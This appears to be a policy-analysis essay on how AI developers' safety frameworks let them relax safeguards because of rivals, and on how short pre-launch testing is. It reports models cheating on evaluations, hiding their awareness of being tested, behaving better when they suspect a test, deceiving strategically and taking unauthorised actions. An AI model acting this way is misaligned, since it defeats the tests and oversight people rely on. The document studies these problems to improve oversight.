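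Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

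When developers launch within weeks of one another, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is far ahead. Its commitment to match careful rivals also doesn't apply if even one competitor at that level can't make a convincing safety argument, or if Anthropic can't find out whether that competitor can make one.

The difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses matters most when companies know little about each other. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has evidence that a rival is careless, so without that evidence they stay in place. Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or well behind, so without it the company is free to proceed.

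Anthropic's policy contains other restraints. The company plans to keep its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the risk report behind the decision. This is in addition to approval by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The report must compare Anthropic's models and precautions with those of its competitors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

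### How Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was much stricter. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, according to the summary in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Without those safeguards, it would have to stop, even if its rivals carried on. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

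In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception. It said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind and Meta published their own competitor provisions four months later, and OpenAI did so in April 2025. They may have followed Anthropic's example, or the same commercial pressure may have led each to the same idea.

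Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk depends on every developer, so a company that pauses alone may achieve little. It argues that pausing alone may even make matters worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

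When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems with the old policy. Tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had been slow to act, and some precautions needed for later models might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

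Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by choosing definitions it could easily meet, but it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the purpose of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts part of this defence, arguing that, on balance, honesty about a company's limits is better than commitments the company won't follow. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company discloses about itself.

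Anthropic's account of its own influence makes that worry more plausible. The company credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If so, a looser policy could encourage rivals to relax theirs. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, where one developer pauses for safety while careless ones move ahead, has not yet arisen. It therefore has no direct evidence of how much a lone pause would hurt the developer or how rivals would respond.

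The new policy still allows a pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But rivals and regulators can rely less on a freedom to pause than on a promise to pause under stated conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, for example, a company holds back partly because it can predict how its rival will respond.

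### What a company must establish before it relaxes

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its precautions because of a rival has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's precautions are weaker, and that lowering its own precautions won't meaningfully raise the total risk.

Developers struggle to measure dangerous abilities even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it couldn't determine whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It would know still less about a competitor's model. The competitor's published results may come from different tests, leave out important abilities or exaggerate the model's performance. If a company overestimates its rival's model, it may relax its own safety rules when no other model is comparably dangerous. Companies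 have sometimes tested one another's models, and doing so regularly would help.

Precautions are even harder to compare, because many of them don't show in a model's replies. A competitor may keep its monitoring secret for security reasons, or filter dangerous material out of its training data. Different methods can also protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they can't reliably rate anyone else's.

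Similarity between chatbots only partly helps a company judge how safe a rival's product is. If a rival's product runs on an open-weight model, a company can test that model's abilities itself, but the tests won't reveal what filters or monitoring the rival has added.

To judge the effect on total risk, a company must decide how large an increase counts as meaningful, which the frameworks don't define. It must also predict how users will behave, including those who want to do harm. The company making these judgements stands to save time and money if it concludes that it may relax its safety rules.

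### An example with two chatbots

Suppose chatbots A and B each have 500 million risky conversations a year, such as those with people in a mental health crisis. A handles one in a million of them badly, and B handles five in a million that way. A's developer then notices that B is less safe and loosens A's safeguards.

| | A's failures per million | A's failures | B's failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
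| Before | 1 | 500 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| After A loosens | 4 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 4,500 |

The total has risen by half, but A is still safer than B, so it would satisfy OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival. To satisfy the other condition, A would have to argue that 1,500 additional failures were not a meaningful increase. B's failures don't cancel out A's, because they affect different people.

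Anthropic's worry about one company showing restraint alone would apply here if A's strictness drove users to B. Each million risky conversations that moved from A to B would cause four more failures. In this example, strictness would do more harm than loosening to four failures per million only if more than three quarters of A's 500 million risky conversations (375 million) moved to B.

The clauses cover catastrophic or severe harm, so they wouldn't normally apply to bad medical advice given to one user or a single conversation that worsens a delusion. Williams and colleagues use such cases to show that harm can grow with the number of people exposed. They see a similar problem with loss of control, which the frameworks do cover. If one badly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second with the same chance nearly doubles the chance of an escape.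 The two models might also make each other harder to contain.

### When a wrongdoer can choose a chatbot

The argument for relaxing safeguards is stronger when the danger comes from someone who looks for the weakest product. Suppose a person wants help with a biological weapon, and two equally capable chatbots, A and B, could provide it. The person has a 20% chance of getting past B's safeguards. A's developer is considering a change that would raise the chance of getting past A's safeguards from 1% to 15%.

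| What the person does | Chance of success with A at 1% | Chance of success with A at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that B is weaker and uses only B | 20% | 20% |
| Uses only A, the better-known product | 1% | 15% |
| Tries both, with independent chances | 21% | 32% |

The competitor clauses are based on the case in the top row, where A's strictness makes no difference. But its strictness makes a large difference if the person doesn't know about B or finds it hard to use, and Williams and colleagues consider both possibilities realistic. A less capable but famous chatbot may attract more wrongdoers than an obscure one with weaker safeguards, and running an open-weight model takes more skill and equipment than opening a website.

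Even a well-informed wrongdoer gains when A relaxes its rules if the two chatbots fail in different ways. If every trick that worked on A also worked on B, trying both would give a 20% chance whether or not A relaxed its rules, so similarity strengthens the case for relaxing in this respect. But even similar chatbots may have different strengths, and a person could use one for part of a task and the other for the rest. Williams and colleagues think two risky models would probably give a wrongdoer more help than one.

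Small changes can also add up. Suppose six companies relax their safeguards in turn, and each raises the total risk by 5%, an increase it considers too small to matter. The total risk would rise by about a third, although no company had broken its own rule. Safeguards could also weaken suddenly if one careless release gave several companies a reason to relax them at once.

A company that relaxes a safeguard might also weaken its position in court. It showed that it knew of the danger when it adopted the safeguard, so it would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

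### Changes that companies don't announce

Companies can loosen their safety rules by rewriting them, as well as through competitor clauses. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of safety frameworks to see what had changed and whether the companies' own accounts disclosed the changes. Of the twelve developers that had published frameworks, seven had issued at least two labelled versions. The study covers 710 commitments across twelve revisions, including 173 new ones.

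The coders looked for each commitment from an earlier version in the next one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what a test result would lead to. Rewording alone didn't count. If a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, the coders were to code it as weakened.

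The coders then checked each material change against the company's changelog, announcement or other published account. They asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. On the strict measure, the companies failed to identify 252 of the 392 material changes fully, or 64%. On the lenient measure, which accepts an account that names the general kind of commitment but not what happened to it, the share falls to 30%. The results for the four companies compared above were as follows:

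| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified | Not identified at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI 1 to 2 (2025) | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
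| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |

The companies announced some of the best-known changes, including OpenAI's competitor clause and the end of Anthropic's unilateral promise, but not all of them. One unannounced change, a footnote in OpenAI's version 2, matters for families of similar models. If a model falls below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold, versions distilled, further trained or compressed from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is not among the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog. Google DeepMind's announcement described its danger thresholds as "sharpened", but the company removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That threshold had referred to progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024, and now refers only to substantial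 acceleration over historical rates.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. This excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of those as strengthening would lower the share to just under half, although a new commitment may be weak or may matter less than the one it replaced. The latest revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. In their accounts of the changes, they did not fully identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

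None of these figures shows why a company made a change. The company may have loosened a rule to keep up with a rival, or because it had learned that the rule did little good. In 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often rather than thoroughly.

The coding also has weaknesses, which Zhu describes in detail. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the commitments independently. Claude models, made by one of the companies the study was judging, did the first round of coding and all the repeat checks. On a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about whether a company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all. Agreement on announcements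 was about 0.6 on the usual scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The customary minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

Most of that disagreement was about whether changes were fully or partially announced, which affects the strict share (64%) more than the lenient share (30%). In the sample, the strict share was 52% and 55% under the other models' codes, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The shares also fell when Zhu grouped the changes by section of each document, from 64% to 49% for the strict share and from 30% to 20% for the lenient share.

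Some judgements are open to dispute even when the coders agree. The coding rules treat Google DeepMind's version 2.0 as having no provision on marginal risk relative to competitors, but in that version the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on what others did. A reader could reasonably call the later clause on marginal risk either a new loosening or a narrower form of an existing one.

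California and the European Union already regulate such revisions to some extent. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a materially changed framework within 30 days. The EU's voluntary code calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires the list of every changed commitment that Zhu recommends, and neither clearly rules out competitor clauses. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU code appears to allow comparisons with open-weight models for security decisions but is unclear on other safety precautions.

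Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though not of version 3.0, its largest. Zhu checked the marked-up copy of the next revision, version 3.1, and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. Readers of a marked-up copy still have to work out which edits matter and whether they make the policy stricter or looser.

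## How much testing is done before a launch?

Most commitments in a safety framework depend on test results, and good tests take time. For models released in 2025 and 2026, most outside testers whose testing periods are public had between three working days and three weeks. There is hardly any dated evidence on how long the developers' own staff had.

### Anonymous accounts

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the claims to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and they found some worrying abilities only after two months. They had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One tester called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke,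 OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

In July 2026, some testers also complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

These accounts are hard to check. The testers didn't give their names, and people unhappy with their working conditions have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who are content.

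### Periods on record

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers have stated publicly. An Anthropic model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The main ones since September 2024 are as follows:

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Stated period |
|---|---|---|---|
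| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
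| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing AI models, and SecureBio is a private group that studies biological risks.

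The public record is vaguer for earlier models, but it fits the claim that testers once had months. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 seven months before launch. Outside testers began trying to provoke bad behaviour from GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024.

Testing time had therefore dropped from months to days by September 2024, at least for some testers, but the figures since then don't show a steady decline. METR's testing periods grew from about a week to three weeks during 2025. The UK institute's testing time fell from eight days to three working days between two Claude Opus models released ten weeks apart. METR had at least twice as long to test o3 as the "less than a week" in the newspaper report, but both accounts can be true because OpenAI used several groups of testers and may have given them different amounts of time.

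Many releases are missing because nobody published how long their testing lasted. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI gave it access to, but not for how long. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation reports between November 19, 2025 and June 26, 2026, though OpenAI released four numbered models in that time. Apollo Research assessed all four, according to the list in its *Scheming research*, so a model missing from one group's list may still have been tested by another.

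Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers and most methods of testing. Only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close. It began four weeks before release, or 20 business days, but METR did its work in three weeks, and it is unclear whether the access lasted until launch day. The UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the time in the Code.

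Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes the work that developers' own staff do on models' behaviour during development as "already very rushed and resource-constrained". This is an impression, but Apollo works with several developers.

### What the US government gets

CAISI signed agreements in 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release.

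In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for earlier access to their most capable models. The government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days is about 21 business days, so a developer that granted the full period would just meet the European standard. But 30 days is a maximum, developers take part voluntarily, and the order applies only to models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold.

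Outsiders can't find out how much time the government has had for testing. The White House finished the detailed rules in August but had no plans to publish them (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Gizmodo reported in June that CAISI might lose the ability to publish its findings.

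### What testers can't do in a week

Testers first try to get a model to show everything it can do, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task in a plain chat window may succeed with more time to reason, software tools or further training. Testers also ask for a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. Each of these steps takes time to set up for a new model.

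The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine developers disclose about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each described several methods for their leading models, and xAI described one. The index found no description from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Testers must also repeat each task, because a model may respond differently every time. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, ten attempts would reveal the ability 65% of the time and thirty attempts 96% of the time. Meta allowed its Muse Spark model up to 30 attempts at some hacking challenges, while Anthropic ran ten trials of each challenge in one set of tests for Claude Opus 4.7.

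The results then need interpretation, and the conclusions can depend heavily on it, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR concluded that none of these was a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

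A short period before launch also makes it more likely that outsiders test an unfinished model. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early one of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo found that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. That was a useful warning for Anthropic, but it doesn't establish how the released model behaved. Outsiders sometimes get the finished model, as when METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without safeguards.

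If testers find a serious fault, the developer needs time to fix it and somebody needs time to check the fix. METR shared its preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. If METR had found a serious fault, OpenAI would have had to retrain and retest the model within six days or postpone the launch.

The slowest tests are experiments with people, such as uplift trials. Researchers give one group an AI model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well each does a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for it. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, which it released ten weeks later. Lack of time may not be the reason, since Anthropic has found such trials ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial from OpenAI after GPT-5.

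### Caps, costs and permission

More days wouldn't help much if testers couldn't use them fully. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access, limited information and lack of time as common problems. It also notes that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

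Harder tests cost more as well. The testing company EquiStamp was asked for a benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Some experiments need more computing equipment than any outside group has. So for one set of worst-case tests, OpenAI had outsiders review its methods and evidence instead of running the tests themselves.

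Testers also need the developer's permission. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks the short periods and usage limits result from this dependence. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free use of models from the companies. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

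A developer can also refuse to let an outside body test a model before release. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without first letting the UK AI Security Institute test it (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, and had reported a few weeks earlier that the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's reason isn't public, so the refusal may be unrelated to that report.

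### How many conversations would reveal a rare fault?

Even with unlimited access, testers can easily miss a fault that appears once in many thousands of conversations. Suppose a chatbot fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So testers who see no failures in n conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

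| Test conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But a developer that has seen no failures in 30,000 test conversations can't rule out 10,000 failures in 100 million public ones.

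A person who read one conversation a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 62 working days to read 30,000. Another AI model can read them much faster, but it makes mistakes. If it detects only half of the failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. A tester with a usage cap of 500 conversations an hour could run 36,000 in three days without a break, enough for a bound of 1 in 12,000.

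The count also restarts after a fix, because the earlier conversations came from a different version of the model. The formula works only if the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Thirty thousand variations on 300 questions provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate questions from users.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI have tried to make pre-launch tests resemble real use. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Other AI models search these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. The researchers use the resulting rates as forecasts for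 the new model, then compare them with the rates in real use after launch.

The researchers applied the method to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They analysed the three earlier models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

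When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, it was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Those tests use prompts that had caused trouble before. They measure how a model handles difficult requests, but evidently don't show whether users will see more or fewer failures.

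The simulation did less well against a simpler method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall, but the results for GPT-5.4 didn't support this. The simulation's estimates were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, they were closer for 8. The old rates are a good guide when a new version behaves much like the last one, but nobody knows before launch which rates will change.

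The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real set-ups. They suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies were generated by different software from that which serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since corrected this. Simulating a model's tools realistically is a separate problem that remains difficult. They also find that the simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is limited evidence that the method catches new faults in general, because calculator hacking was the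 only significant new fault they know of in ChatGPT over the period.

The simulation is likely to miss very rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The simulation also tests only one reply at a time, and it can't show how people will use a tool that the old chatbot didn't have. The main experiments didn't include business customers or conversations with attached files.

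A company launching its first chatbot has no old conversations to replay, and outside testers normally can't see a developer's conversations. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave more often. WildChat is an easy first check for a new company or an outsider, but a much weaker one than OpenAI can run on its own models.

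### Models that recognise a test

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When the OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Exam-style questions and requests to save an answer under a particular file name made many of the standard tests recognizable.

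Models may behave better when they think someone is checking. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI tested this with o3 by editing the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who saw only the unedited results would have underestimated how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

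Counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test isn't enough to measure how often it suspects one. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the possibility in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that Sol suspected tests less often or that it wrote down its suspicions less often. Anthropic found signs of the second pattern in one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview. Tools that read the model's internal activity detected unspoken awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%.

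Extra days of ordinary testing wouldn't solve this, because the model could recognise the extra tests too. Testers need to read the model's full reasoning and ideally examine its internal activity, but developers don't always allow either. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, they could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's. In a later round of this work, the institute advised caution about its own results, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

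Testers still need time to design experiments that a new model won't recognize as tests. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and had less time than that for testing. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

### Is the period before launch the right thing to measure?

A defender of fast launches can argue that the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how much testing was done. One person reading a conversation a minute would need about 11 years of working days to read the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study. Automated tests can cover more in days than a team could by hand in months, and a developer can run the same tests on every version. Automation also helps METR, whose *Progress Report* (2025) credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with catching many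 cases of cheating and helping to establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

This argument is good for faults that testers already know how to recognise, but weaker for faults no one has thought of, such as the abilities that GPT-4's testers discovered only after two months. Automated tests also share the weaknesses of the models that run them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objects that most of that model's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude, and that Anthropic's formal tests had become too easy to show whether the model was dangerous. If tests are too easy, running them faster adds little, because repeating them doesn't reveal what a harder test would.

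Apollo argues that the usual tests just before launch come too late. A model can do harm as soon as the developer's staff start using or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5 that developers should ideally assess such dangers before or during training. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely.

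Apollo wants outsiders to examine the training itself, for example by testing a series of checkpoints, inspecting the training data, and reviewing how the developer responded to warning signs. An early checkpoint might reveal aims that the model has learned to hide by the end of training. Apollo is very uncertain how likely this is, and it has an interest in the proposal because it plans to carry out such assessments itself. But the proposal would also ease the conflict between safety and speed, because these tests can run during training, whereas testing a finished model delays its release.

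The main obstacle is secrecy. Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable assets, and an outsider can't forget a trade secret after learning it. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small portions of data, on computers the developer controls.

The developer may not settle the system prompt, filters and tools until shortly before launch. Tests during training therefore can't replace all the later ones, and the finished product has to be tested in the days that remain.

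## Can tests of one chatbot tell us about a similar one?

Test results from one chatbot apply to similar ones to some extent, which can save outside testers a lot of work, since they often get only a few days with a new model. Models from different companies make many of the same factual mistakes, so an error in one is a reason to look for it in the rest. But how a chatbot handles dangerous requests depends more on its later training, filters and tools, and a company can change any of these without the product looking different to users.

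### What a rival's record is worth

Choi and colleagues, whose model of launch timing appeared earlier, also work out how a company should revise its estimate of risk when it learns about a rival's product. The calculation uses the chance λ that a product is unsafe, the correlation ρ between the two products' risks, and the chance β that testing detects an unsafe product. Suppose λ is 0.2, ρ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, and testing never flags a safe product.

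The chance that both products are unsafe is λ² + ρλ(1 − λ), or 12%. Among 1,000 pairs of products, the full breakdown is as follows:

| Company's own product | Rival's product | Pairs | Pairs left after a clean test of the company's own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 720 | 720 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 80 | 80 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 80 | 16 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 120 | 24 |

A clean test leaves 840 pairs, and the company's own product is unsafe in 40 of them, so the test lowers the risk from 20% to about 4.8%. If the rival's product has also proved safe, only the 736 pairs in the first and third rows remain, and the risk is 16 in 736, or about 2.2%. If the rival's product has proved unsafe, the risk is 24 in 104, or about 23%, so the company should be more worried than it was before any testing, despite its clean result.

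In general, let q be the risk to the company's own product, given only the rival's record. It is λ(1 − ρ) if the rival's product has proved safe and λ + ρ(1 − λ) if it has proved unsafe. After a clean test, the risk falls to

q(1 − β) / (1 − βq).

Choi and colleagues show that a clean test outweighs a rival's failure only if β, the share of unsafe products that testing detects, is greater than ρ/[λ + ρ(1 − λ)]. In this example, that threshold is 83%.

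A rival product's failure is stronger evidence than its success. A company that has not tested its own product, and thinks there is a 20% chance it is unsafe, should lower that estimate to 10% if the rival's product proves safe but raise it to 60% if the rival's proves unsafe.

A few weeks on the market without a known problem are weaker evidence, since some faults take longer to appear. If an unsafe product has only a 50% chance of showing its fault before the next company must decide, a rival's clean record leaves a risk of 3.6% instead of 2.2%.

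The result also depends heavily on ρ. After a clean test and a rival's failure, the risk is 4.8% if ρ is 0, about 12% if it is 0.25 and about 70% if it is 0.9. There is no measured ρ for real chatbots, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of how often language models make the same mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

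| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

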